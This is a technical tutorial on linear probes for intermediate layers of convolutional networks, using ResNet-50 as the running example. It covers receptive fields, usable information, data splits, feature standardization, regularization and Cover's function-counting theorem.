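# Linear probing of intermediate layers in convolutional networks

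## What a linear probe is and what its score measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to measure how easily properties of the input can be read from them. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe trains. If the probe can predict a property of a photograph, such as the animal in it, from one layer's activations, then that property is easy to read from that layer. Probing several layers in turn shows how the network transforms an image between the input pixels and the final prediction.

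Linear probing works on any kind of neural network. Convolutional networks, which process images, pose a particular difficulty because each layer outputs a map with a great many numbers. The running example is ResNet-50, an image classifier that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

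### What a convolutional layer computes

An image enters ResNet-50 as a 224×224 grid with three numbers (red, green, blue) at each position. A convolutional layer slides small filters over this grid. Each filter is a block of weights, for instance 7×7×3. At each stop, the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath them and adds up the products to get one value in a new grid. Because the weights are the same at every stop, a filter that responds to vertical edges responds to them anywhere in the image.

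One filter's responses at all positions form a channel, and a layer's channels together form its feature map. (*A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) instead calls each single channel a feature map.) Filters in later layers work the same way, but each one spans all the channels of the layer below.

The distance between stops is the stride. For an input i positions wide, a filter of width k, a stride of s and a border of p zeros on each side, Dumoulin and Visin give the width of the output as

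⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1.

ResNet-50 starts with 64 filters of size 7×7 at stride 2. With three zeros of padding on each side, an input 224 pixels wide gives an output ⌊(224 + 6 − 7) / 2⌋ + 1 = 112 positions wide. A pooling layer then keeps only the largest value in each 3×3 window, also at stride 2, which halves the width to 56.

Between convolutions, the network applies a ReLU, a function that replaces every negative value with zero. Convolutions are linear, so without a non-linear function between them, any stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation.

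The rest of ResNet-50 consists of 16 blocks in four stages. Each block applies a 1×1, a 3×3 and another 1×1 convolution to its input x, adds the result F(x) to x, and applies a ReLU. The network then averages each channel of the last feature map over all positions and passes the 2,048 averages to a linear classifier for the 1,000 classes.

| Stage | Blocks | Feature map | Receptive field in pixels |
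|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 56×56×256 | 35×35 |
| 2 | 4 | 28×28×512 | 99×99 |
| 3 | 6 | 14×14×1024 | 291×291 |
| 4 | 3 | 7×7×2048 | 483×483 |

The last column gives the receptive field, the region of the input image that can affect one position of the feature map. It grows with depth. If rₗ is its width after layer l, kₗ the width of that layer's filters and s₁, s₂ and so on the strides, then

rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + (kₗ − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁, with r₀ = 1.

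The receptive field of ResNet-50 is 1 + 6 = 7 pixels wide after the first convolution, and the pooling layer adds 2 × 2 to make it 11. After that, only the 3×3 convolutions widen it, since a 1×1 filter adds nothing. Each 3×3 convolution adds 8 pixels in stage 1, 16 in stage 2, 32 in stage 3 and 64 in stage 4. The final width is 483 pixels, which matches the figure in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019). This assumes that each stage shrinks the map before its first 3×3 convolution. In a version of the network that puts the stride on that convolution, the final width is 427.

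*Size Matters* (Richter, Byttner and colleagues, 2021), an otherwise useful preprint that probes convolutional networks, misprints the receptive field formula, with (kₗ − 2) in place of (kₗ − 1). Richter and colleagues correctly say that the first layer's receptive field equals its kernel size, but the printed formula makes it one pixel less.

The receptive field is an upper limit on which pixels a position can depend on. After stage 4 it is wider than the whole image, so every position can in principle depend on every pixel. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence of pixels falls off from the center of the field in a bell curve and is concentrated in a fraction of the theoretical area.

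### The probe

Write h for the list of numbers that a layer produces for one image. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, define the probe as

f(h) = softmax(W h + b).

W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b holds one offset per class, so W h + b gives each class a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability the probe gave to the correct class). The labels can differ from the classes the network was trained to predict. For a yes-or-no property, the probe reduces to logistic regression, and for a quantity such as an angle, it uses linear regression instead.

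This training problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. If the class scores are u₁ to u_D, the loss on one image of class y is log(exp u₁ + … + exp u_D) − u_y. With h fixed, every score is a linear function of W and b. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is convex, and it stays convex after subtracting a linear term and averaging over images. Repeated training runs on the same layer and data should therefore reach the same training loss, whatever the starting weights. A low score can then be attributed to the features, the labels or the amount of data rather than to bad luck in the optimization. Alain and Bengio avoid probes with several layers partly because those would lose this property.

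The other requirement is that no gradient may flow from the probe back into the network. Ordinary training passes error signals backward through the layers and adjusts each one to reduce the error. If the probe's errors did the same, the layer would change to suit the probe, and the probe's score would reflect changes the probe itself had caused. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system. Inception v3, another image classifier, has a side branch whose errors do train the main network, so the branch is part of the training method and not a probe. Once a network has finished training, researchers can easily keep the probe separate by computing the activations once, storing them, and fitting the probe to the stored numbers.

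### Less information, better scores

Alain and Bengio fitted probes for the 1,000 ImageNet classes throughout a trained ResNet-50, using the average of each channel as input. The error on validation images fell from 88 percent after the first stage to 31 percent after the last. (Their table prints the first-stage map as 28×28. The correct size is 56×56, as in the architecture table of He and colleagues.)

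As a measurement of information this would be impossible. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, covers any chain X → Y → Z in which Z depends on X only by way of Y. It states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another on average. Put the class for X, the feature map of stage 1 for Y and that of stage 4 for Z. Stage 4 computes its map from stage 1's map and nothing else, so it cannot contain more information about the class. Nor can any layer contain more than the pixels do.

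Mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, printed as a picture and as a hex dump, which is the image file's raw bytes written as digits and letters. The hex dump contains more information, but only the picture would help someone on the savannah decide quickly whether to run.

A toy network illustrates the same point. Its input is an image of two pixels, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the label is 1 if exactly one pixel is lit. The pixels determine the label completely, yet the linear probe on them with the lowest cross-entropy gives every image a probability of one half. The network's hidden layer has two units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The label equals h₁ − 2h₂, so a linear probe on this layer can classify every image correctly. But the hidden layer carries only 1.5 bits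 about the image, compared with 2 for the pixels, because when one pixel is lit, the layer's values are the same whichever pixel it is.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this into a definition. They fix a family V of permitted predictors and define the usable information, or V-information, as

I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h).

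H_V(y) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that a member of V can reach without any input, and H_V(y | h) is the lowest it can reach with h. If V contains every function, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers with a softmax, H_V(y | h) is the loss of the best linear probe. With 1,000 equally common classes, guessing without any input gives a loss of about 10 bits per image, so a held-out probe loss of 4 bits shows that a linear classifier can use about 6 bits of the information in h. In the toy network, the usable information is zero at the pixels and one bit at the hidden layer.

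Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted message formally contains all the information in the plain text, but a program that processes ordinary language can extract almost none of it until someone decrypts the message. They conclude that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, argues that nothing is violated, because processing makes existing information more usable without adding any. The dispute is about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and does not cover V-information, which is a different quantity.

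A probe score therefore describes both a layer and a type of classifier. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls this an identifiability problem, because a high score may reflect a powerful probe as well as an informative layer, and notes that researchers disagree about the remedy. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports that some researchers think the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of the information in a layer. That seems right for mutual information, but it makes the estimate rather useless for comparing layers, because a perfect estimate would be highest at the input pixels and could only stay level or fall in later layers, whatever the network had learned.

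A linear probe is a more natural measure because the network's own last step is also linear. Training a probe for the ImageNet classes on the channel averages of stage 4 amounts to refitting ResNet-50's final layer. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) observes that in the deeper ResNet-152, probe accuracy on 300 classes peaks only at the end of the network, where the last feature map, its average and the class scores must all give the same result. A probe's score at an earlier layer therefore shows how well the network would classify if its final step came right after that layer.

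### From feature extraction to measurement

Researchers were testing networks layer by layer before the term "linear probe" was in use. In *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011) used a Gaussian kernel to measure how similar each pair of inputs was in its activations at each layer. They then fitted a linear model to the d leading components of the resulting similarity matrix. Plotting the error against d showed how accurate a model of a given simplicity could be at each layer. Deeper layers gave lower errors with fewer components. Because the kernel is nonlinear, the model was not linear in the activations themselves.

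Plain linear classifiers on frozen layers came into wide use because they worked well in practice. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) took a network trained on ImageNet and fitted linear classifiers to its later layers for other tasks. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, they used 30 training images per class. A linear support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest margin, reached 77.1 percent accuracy on layer 5 and 84.8 percent on layer 6. With additional regularization, layer 6 gave 86.9 percent, 2.6 points better than the best earlier method, which combined five kinds of hand-designed features.

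*CNN Features off-the-shelf* (Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues, 2014) applied the same method to many tasks with another network. It also reported training a linear classifier on the output of every layer to find which depth worked best for classifying objects in a standard photo collection. This was effectively a probing study, although its purpose was to choose good features.

Alain and Bengio introduced the term "probe" in 2016 and changed the classifier's purpose, using it to study the network. Belinkov traces probing in language research to 2015 work on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, and describes the proposal for vision as concurrent.

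### Retraining and fine-tuning as alternatives

A linear probe takes the least computation of three common ways to evaluate a layer. The other two are freezing the network up to that layer and retraining everything above it from random weights, and continuing to train the whole network on a new task (fine-tuning).

| Method | What stays fixed | What learns | Cost | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
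| Linear probe | The whole network | One linear classifier | One pass over the data, then a convex fit | How well can a linear classifier predict the label from this layer as it stands? |
| Retraining above | The layer and all layers below it | All layers above it | A training run for each layer | How good a network can training build on this layer? |
| Fine-tuning | Nothing | Every layer | A training run for each starting point | How good a start do these weights give? |

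Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) wrote the classic study of the two compute-heavy methods, *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They split the ImageNet classes at random into halves A and B, with 500 classes and about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. They copied the first n layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on either the same half or the other. Accuracy on B barely fell when they copied the first one or two layers from A, fell slightly with the first three, and fell more with the first four to seven.

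Part of the loss in accuracy was not caused by the change of task. When Yosinski and colleagues froze the lower layers of the B network and retrained the upper ones on B again, accuracy fell short of the original for cuts at layers 3 to 6, and most of all at 4 and 5. The frozen layers were sufficient for the original accuracy, because the original network had reached it with them, but retraining the upper layers did not recover it. They attribute this to fragile co-adaptation, meaning that neighboring layers had adjusted to each other during joint training in ways that the upper layers could not relearn alone. A retraining score therefore depends on both the quality of the frozen layer and the difficulty of optimizing the layers above it. A linear probe avoids this problem because training it is a convex optimization problem.

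Fine-tuning obscures what the layer originally contained even more, because it changes the layer. Networks that started from the other half's features and then fine-tuned every layer beat those trained from scratch by 1.6 points on average, which is a good reason to fine-tune if the aim is an accurate classifier. Razavian and colleagues also cite a gain in object detection, where fine-tuning raised the precision score on a standard benchmark from 46.2 to 53.1. We can infer little from either gain about what the layer contained before fine-tuning.

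Fitting a linear probe takes far less computing time than training a full network. Each data point in the study by Yosinski and colleagues took 9.5 days on a graphics processor of the time. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through ResNet-50, and about 6,000 per second through a probe reading stored activations from disk. At those speeds, one pass through ImageNet takes about three and a half hours, and each later pass for the probe takes three and a half minutes. Faster hardware has since shortened these times, but a full training run still takes many times longer than a linear fit.

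The methods can also give opposite results for the same layer. Early layers get very low probe scores for object classes, yet Yosinski and colleagues could rebuild a network with full accuracy on top of the first two. A low score there means that much of the processing happens in later layers, not that the early layer works badly.

### Present, decodable, used

People often confuse three claims about probes: that a property is present in a layer, that it can be linearly decoded from the layer, and that the network uses it. One such property is whether a photograph shows an indoor or outdoor scene. Donahue and colleagues found that the two kinds of photographs formed separate clusters in layer 6 of their network, although it had been trained only on object classes.

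Presence, the weakest claim, means that some function, however complicated, could recover the property from the activations better than chance. Nearly anything visible in a photograph is present in the early layers in this sense, so the claim is seldom worth making. A probe tests linear decodability, which means that a linear classifier can predict the property on images it was not trained on, with higher accuracy than suitable controls. Use means that the network's output depends on the property as this layer encodes it. To test for use, researchers must intervene by changing the activations and observing the output.

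If a linear probe can decode a property from a layer, information about that property is present there, but little else follows. In the two-pixel network, the label is present in the pixels, but a linear probe cannot decode it from them. The network still uses that combination of pixels to produce its answer, so a network can use a property at a layer where no linear probe detects it. A low score therefore does not show that the network lacks any representation of the property, although some early probing papers, as Belinkov documents, interpreted it that way.

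A high probe score does not prove that the network uses the property. Belinkov describes experiments on language models in which every training example had the same value of some property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes sometimes learned to predict it from the activations anyway. Belinkov also reviews studies in which models tended to rely on properties that were easy to extract. A high score is therefore some reason to suspect that the network uses a property, but whether it does still needs to be checked.

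Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a statement about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples is a network that researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were 62 to 75 percent accurate. When the researchers relabeled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 percent. By the same standard, "ResNet-50 encodes indoor scenes" is too vague to test. A testable version would specify the layer and dataset, such as "a linear probe on stage 3 of ResNet-50 separates the indoor from the outdoor photographs in this dataset".

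## Setting up the probe: labels, layer, data and fitting

To set up a linear probe, a researcher must choose which labels to predict, where in the network to read the activations, which images to use and how to fit the weights. Changing the fitting procedure alone has moved scores by more than 30 points on an unchanged network.

### Labels

The classes a network was trained to predict are the natural labels for studying how it solves its task. For ResNet-50, these are the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the probe's score at each stage measures how close that stage comes to the final classification.

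Probing a layer with labels from another dataset measures how useful the layer is for a different task, and the best layer can change with the labels. *Self-labelling via Simultaneous Clustering and Representation Learning* (Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2019) lists probe accuracies (in percent) for AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers. Places is a dataset of photographs in 205 scene classes.

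| Network trained on | Probe labels | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet | Places | 22.7 | 34.8 | 38.4 | 39.4 | 38.7 |
| Places | Places | 22.1 | 35.1 | 40.2 | 43.3 | 44.6 |

The ImageNet network's accuracy rises through layer 5 with ImageNet labels but peaks at layer 4 with scene labels. Its scene accuracy drops by only 0.7 points from layer 4 to layer 5, but the network trained on Places gains 1.3 points, so the last layer seems to specialize in the task the network learned. ImageNet and Places scores aren't directly comparable, because random guessing is right 0.1 percent of the time with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 0.5 percent of the time with Places' 205.

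The probe's labels can also change which network looks best. In *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) trained networks to reassemble shuffled pieces of photographs, a task that needs no labels. On a 20-class object dataset, training on 14 million ImageNet pictures gave features as good as training on 100 million general photographs. For scene classes, one million of the general photographs were enough to match the 14 million from ImageNet.

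The labels can also mark a concept, such as whether a photograph contains stripes. A linear probe can only show whether the concept is linearly decodable from a given part of the network. Alain and Bengio describe this kind of probing as testing whether that part contains any information about some factor, which is too broad a description for a linear probe.

### Before or after the ReLU

A convolution cannot make anything more linearly decodable. If it turns the activations h into Ah + c, then a probe on its output computes

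W(Ah + c) + b = (WA)h + (Wc + b),

which is another linear probe on h. As long as both probes read every position and have no penalty on their weights, the one after the convolution can't fit the training images better than the one before it. The same holds for batch normalization, which in ResNet-50 rescales each channel after a convolution, because a trained network does this with fixed constants.

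A ReLU, by contrast, can change what a linear probe is able to decode. In the two-pixel network from the previous section, the hidden units are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 before the ReLU. Both are linear in the pixels, so a probe on them does no better than a probe on the pixels. The ReLU changes only one value, turning the second unit's −1 into 0 when both pixels are dark. A linear probe can then decode the label perfectly.

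Alain and Bengio found a similar effect in a small convolutional network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They placed probes before and after every convolution, ReLU and pooling step. Even before the network was trained, the probes' test error fell from 8 percent to 2 percent along the network, and the first ReLU reduced it the most.

Probes usually tap the activations after the ReLU, as Asano and colleagues do, because the next layer receives those values. A probe placed before the ReLU can also use negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero. "After layer 4" therefore doesn't fully specify a tap point unless it's clear whether the probe comes before or after the ReLU.

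### Inside a residual block

Each block in ResNet-50 computes ReLU(x + F(x)). The input x travels along the skip connection, while three convolutions on a separate branch compute F(x). A probe can use the output of any of these convolutions, the sum, or the output of the final ReLU.

A probe inside the residual branch can score far below neighboring probes even though the network has lost no information about the classes. Suppose the block's input x already separates cats from dogs, and the branch output F(x) is zero for every image. A probe on F(x) can only guess, but a probe on the sum x + F(x) does exactly as well as a probe on x. A probe on F(x) can also score poorly when the block is useful, because F(x) only has to correct x. If x separates the classes except for cats in snow, F(x) might respond to those images and stay constant on all others, so F(x) alone would barely separate the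 classes.

The recovery at the sum doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality, because the sum depends on x as well as on F(x).

In *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-34, which has two convolutions per block, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes. In the later blocks, probe accuracy zigzagged, rising after the first convolution of each block and falling after the second. This happens because the first convolution takes the previous block's output as input, including everything the skip connection carried, while the second produces only F(x), the residual before the skip connection is added.

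Richter and colleagues conclude that the network skips these blocks and that they waste computation. That is plausible for a network designed for much larger images, but a low probe score on F(x) can't establish it, since a useful correction might score just as low. Comparing the probe scores of the block's input and output is a better test. If the score doesn't rise, the block hasn't made the classes more linearly decodable.

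As a deliberately extreme case, Alain and Bengio gave a network of 128 fully connected layers a skip connection around its entire first half. The network trained successfully, but probing the bypassed half revealed no useful signal.

Branch layers also have fewer channels. In stage 1 of ResNet-50, the first two convolutions of each block output 64 channels and the block outputs 256, so a probe inside the branch has fewer features to use. It's best to use only block outputs when comparing across depth. In the running example, the tap points are the final ReLUs of blocks 3, 7, 13 and 16, where the four stages end.

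### Choosing the images

A probe needs three separate sets of images: training images to fit its weights, validation images to choose settings such as the penalty strength, and test images to measure the score to report.

Researchers often merge the last two. Calvo-González, Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, fitted probes with four learning rates and reported the best of the four validation scores. This does little harm on ImageNet, where 50,000 validation images and an accuracy near 85 percent give a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 50,000), or 0.16 points. Choosing the best of four equally good settings inflates the score by about that much at most. With 500 images, the standard error is 1.6 points, which could easily exceed the difference between two neighboring layers.

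If the network was trained with labels, the probe's images should also be new to the network. Training pushes the late layers to separate the training images by class, and the network classifies some of those images correctly only because it has memorized them. The classes overlap more on new images. Alain and Bengio mention that very large networks can learn random labels for ImageNet. A probe on the last layer of such a network would predict the training images' random labels almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new images.

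Testing a probe on the images used to train the network inflates its scores. The effect is largest in the late layers, so accuracy appears to rise more steeply with depth than it does.

Fitting the probe on the network's training images and testing it on new ones is a less serious problem. The test score fairly measures that probe, but the probe has learned from unusually well-separated features and may do worse on difficult new images than one fitted on images the network hasn't seen. Choosing the penalty on validation images from the network's training set is also a problem, because that penalty may be wrong for new images.

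Alain and Bengio fitted their ResNet-50 probes on the network's training images and measured the error on validation images. They don't report how much reusing the training images affected the error. An easy check would be to fit one probe on 30,000 of the network's training images and another on 30,000 of the 50,000 validation images, then use the remaining 20,000 to choose the penalties and test both probes. Using only images the network wasn't trained on leaves far fewer for fitting, 30 per class in this example compared with about 1,280 in the full training set. Labels from another dataset avoid the problem if the two datasets have no images in common.

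### One pass through the network

The network must be in evaluation mode when it computes the activations. In training mode, batch normalization uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so an image's activations would depend on the other images in its batch. Each pass would also update the stored averages, so the network would slowly change even without gradients. The protocol in *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2022) keeps these statistics fixed while the probe trains.

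One pass over the images can save the activations at every tap point. At the speeds Alain and Bengio measured, 100 passes over ImageNet would take 15 days without saved activations and less than ten hours with them. If the probe uses only each channel's average, the four tap points give 3,840 numbers per image. In 32-bit precision, that is about 20 gigabytes for ImageNet, far less than whole feature maps would take.

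Saving the activations for reuse requires a fixed crop of each image. Calvo-González and colleagues save them from the center crop. Other protocols take a new random crop of each image on every pass through the data, so the network has to run again each time. *VICReg* (2021) does this for a ResNet-50 trained without labels. Random crops give the probe more varied training data, and scores from fixed and random crops are not strictly comparable.

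Cropping at test time can matter even more. Asano and colleagues tested their probes on a single center crop and on ten crops per image with the predictions averaged. For one of their networks, using ten crops raised accuracy from 41.4 to 47.1 percent at layer 4, but only from 20.3 to 22.5 percent at layer 1.

The probe can also be trained alongside the network, with its gradient blocked from reaching the network. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) reports similar accuracy from this and from fitting the probe afterwards.

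### Standardizing the features

Standardizing means subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the probe's training images. This doesn't change which functions a linear probe can represent, because a weight w on the standardized feature (h − μ)/σ is equivalent to a weight w/σ on h with a different offset. But it has a large effect on how quickly the fit converges and how strongly a penalty shrinks each feature's weight.

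In a linear regression on two uncorrelated features with mean zero and standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, each step of gradient descent on half the mean squared error multiplies the error in a weight by 1 − ησ², where η is the learning rate and σ is the feature's standard deviation. The first feature has a variance of 100, so training diverges if η exceeds 0.02. With η = 0.01, the first weight is correct after one step, but the error in the second is multiplied by 0.9999 per step and takes about 6,900 steps to halve. Standardizing the features lets both weights converge equally fast.

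Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning*, showed how much this can matter. They took four published vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. One of them, DeiT, was trained with labels, and the other three were trained without. They fitted probes for the ImageNet classes using the recipes of different research groups, which differed in learning rate, batch size and other settings. They then repeated the fits with a batch normalization step before the probe, which in effect standardizes the features.

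| Network | DINO recipe | MoCo v3 recipe | DINO recipe, normalized | MoCo v3 recipe, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 79.4 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 78.8 |
| DINO | 76.9 | 70.5 | 76.3 | 75.3 |
| MoCo v3 | 47.8 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 72.1 |
| MAE | 32.3 | 59.1 | 67.4 | 67.4 |

Without normalization, each group's recipe favors its own network. DINO beats MoCo v3 by 29 points under DINO's recipe but loses by almost 3 under MoCo v3's. With normalization, DINO wins by about 3 points under both.

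In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) studied 26 models, including both convolutional networks (ResNet-50s) and transformers. Normalization made no significant difference for some models but helped others a great deal, especially those trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Similarly, if the layers of a single network have activations of different scales, the effect of an unsuitable learning rate could be mistaken for a difference between the layers.

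Channels that are zero for every training image have a standard deviation of zero, so they can't be standardized, and it's safest to drop them. Calvo-González and colleagues scale each image's feature vector to length one instead of standardizing. Unlike standardizing, this removes differences in overall activation strength between images, and because it is nonlinear, the resulting probe is no longer linear in the original activations.

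### Penalty, solver and convergence

A probe with many features can fit accidents of its training images. A penalty on large weights limits this. With an L2 penalty, the probe minimizes

average cross-entropy + λ × (sum of all squared weights),

and an L1 penalty uses the sum of absolute values instead. L2 shrinks all the weights, while L1 sets many of them to exactly zero, so that the probe relies on fewer channels. (This also affects how faithfully the probe reflects what the network uses.) The strength λ should come from validation data, with a separate search for each layer. Goyal and colleagues made the equivalent choice for their support vector machines by three-fold cross-validation, which means fitting on two thirds of the training images, scoring on the rest, and rotating the thirds.

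The penalty also gives training a solution to converge to. If a linear classifier can separate the training images perfectly, scaling up its weights always lowers the cross-entropy, so without a penalty the weights keep growing and the score depends on when training stops.

Convexity rules out local minima that aren't global, but even when a minimum exists, it doesn't guarantee that a given number of steps will reach it. *Paper Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2021), a reader's notes on a 2019 study by Kolesnikov and colleagues, reports that probes trained by stochastic gradient descent were sensitive to the learning rate schedule, and that very long training, about 500 passes over the data, gave higher accuracy.

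Many published protocols stop much earlier. Asano and colleagues trained their ImageNet probes for 36 passes, *Compressive Visual Representations* (2021) used 40, and *VICReg* used 100. Learning rates vary even more. *VICReg* used 0.02, while *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* used 30 for networks trained with SimSiam, as SimSiam's developers recommended. The batch sizes, 256 and 512, are too similar to explain this 1,500-fold difference. The scale of the features may explain some of it, since small activations need large weights.

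In their 2026 protocol, Calvo-González and colleagues use a more careful version of the same approach. They try learning rates from 1.6 to 12.8, put no penalty on the weights, and train for the equivalent of 90 passes. Trying several rates protects against choosing a very bad one, but training for a fixed number of passes doesn't show that the fit has converged.

If the saved features fit in memory, a standard logistic regression solver is simpler because it can stop when the gradient is close to zero. Richter and colleagues ran scikit-learn's SAGA solver for 100 passes. For larger datasets, stochastic gradient descent may be the only practical option. Because the loss is convex, runs with different learning rates or twice as many passes should end at the same training loss. If they don't, at least one has not converged.

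### A recipe and what to report

The following pseudocode assumes a fixed way of shrinking each feature map, written as `shrink`.

```
set network to evaluation mode and turn off gradients
split images new to the network into train, val, test

for each image:
    run the network once on a fixed center crop
    for each tap point: save shrink(activations) and the label

for each tap point:
    drop features that are constant on train
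    standardize all sets with the mean and deviation of train
    for lambda in 1e-6, 1e-5, ..., 10:
        fit W, b on train until the gradient is near zero
        record accuracy on val
    keep the W, b with the best accuracy on val
    measure accuracy on test once
```

If the best λ is at either end of the range, the range is too narrow.

A report should identify the exact network weights, where the activations were taken (including whether this was before or after the ReLU), and how the feature map was shrunk. It should give the labels, the number of images in each set, how the images were cropped, and whether the network had trained on any of them. For the fit, it should state the scaling, the penalty and the values tried for it, the solver, and the stopping rule.

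Reporting training accuracy alongside test accuracy also helps explain a low test score. If both are low in a fit that has converged, either a linear classifier can't separate the classes at that layer or the penalty is too strong. If training accuracy is high and test accuracy is low, the probe is overfitting, and more images might raise test accuracy.

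## Why convolutional feature maps are too large to probe whole

The simplest way to give a feature map to a linear probe is to flatten it, treating every position of every channel as a separate feature. For ResNet-50, this produces hundreds of thousands of features per image. A probe that large takes a lot of storage, but its statistical problems are more lasting. It can fit labels unrelated to the images, and its scores are hard to compare between layers of different sizes.

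### The size of the probe

ResNet-50 halves the map's height and width and doubles its channels from each stage to the next, so the number of features halves.

| Stage | Feature map | Features | Weights for 1,000 classes | Probe size | Saved activations for ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56×56×256 | 802,816 | 803 million | 3.2 GB | 4.1 TB |
| 2 | 28×28×512 | 401,408 | 401 million | 1.6 GB | 2.1 TB |
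| 3 | 14×14×1024 | 200,704 | 201 million | 0.8 GB | 1.0 TB |
| 4 | 7×7×2048 | 100,352 | 100 million | 0.4 GB | 0.5 TB |

These sizes assume four bytes per number. ResNet-50 has roughly 26 million weights, so a probe on its first stage would have about 31 times as many weights as the whole network. Alain and Bengio had the same problem with Inception v3, where a single probe on an early layer took up several gigabytes, more than the network itself.

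A 3.2 GB probe can be trained on one modern graphics processor. Training with momentum requires storing the weights, their gradients and a running average of the gradients, which take up 9.6 GB in all. The saved activations are a bigger problem, because reading those of stage 1 from disk at 2 GB per second takes 34 minutes per pass, or more than two days for 100 passes. Better hardware would solve these memory and speed problems, but not the other problems with probing whole feature maps.

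### Cover's theorem

With enough features, a linear classifier can fit any labels. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) worked out how many features are enough for two classes. The result became known as Cover's function-counting theorem after a journal version appeared in 1965, although Cover credits several earlier authors with proving the count.

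Take N points with d coordinates each. There are 2^N ways to label them with two classes. Suppose the points are in general position, which means that no d of them are linearly dependent. Then the number of labelings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ],

wherever the points lie. A probe's hyperplane need not pass through the origin, because the probe has an offset. The offset works like one extra feature that equals 1 for every image, so d is the number of features plus one.

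We can check the formula on the two-pixel network from the first section. It has four possible images, and a probe on the pixels has d = 3, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labelings out of 16. The two exceptions are the network's label, which is 1 if exactly one pixel is lit, and its reverse.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Start with N points and add another. Every separable labeling of the old points extends to at least one separable labeling of the larger set. It extends to two if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny shift of that hyperplane then puts the point on either side. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are C(N, d−1) labelings of this kind. Therefore

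C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1),

and applying this rule repeatedly leads to the formula.

The share of labelings that a hyperplane can separate is C(N, d)/2^N, which equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. About half the tosses come up heads, so the share is near 1 when N is well below 2d and near 0 when N is well above 2d. For large N, the share falls abruptly near N = 2d.

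With one coin flip for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million images, the average number of heads is 640,000 and the standard deviation is 566. A hyperplane can separate practically any random labeling of the images using the 802,816 features of stage 1, which is 288 standard deviations above the average, but practically none using the 401,408 features of stage 2, which is 422 standard deviations below it.

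| Stage | ImageNet images per feature | Random two-class labelings a hyperplane can separate | Images at which the share is one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | Almost all | 1.61 million |
| 2 | 3.2 | Almost none | 803,000 |
| 3 | 6.4 | Almost none | 401,000 |
| 4 | 12.8 | Almost none | 201,000 |

Most probing datasets are much smaller than ImageNet. With 30,000 training images, N is below d at every stage, so a hyperplane can separate any labeling of the images.

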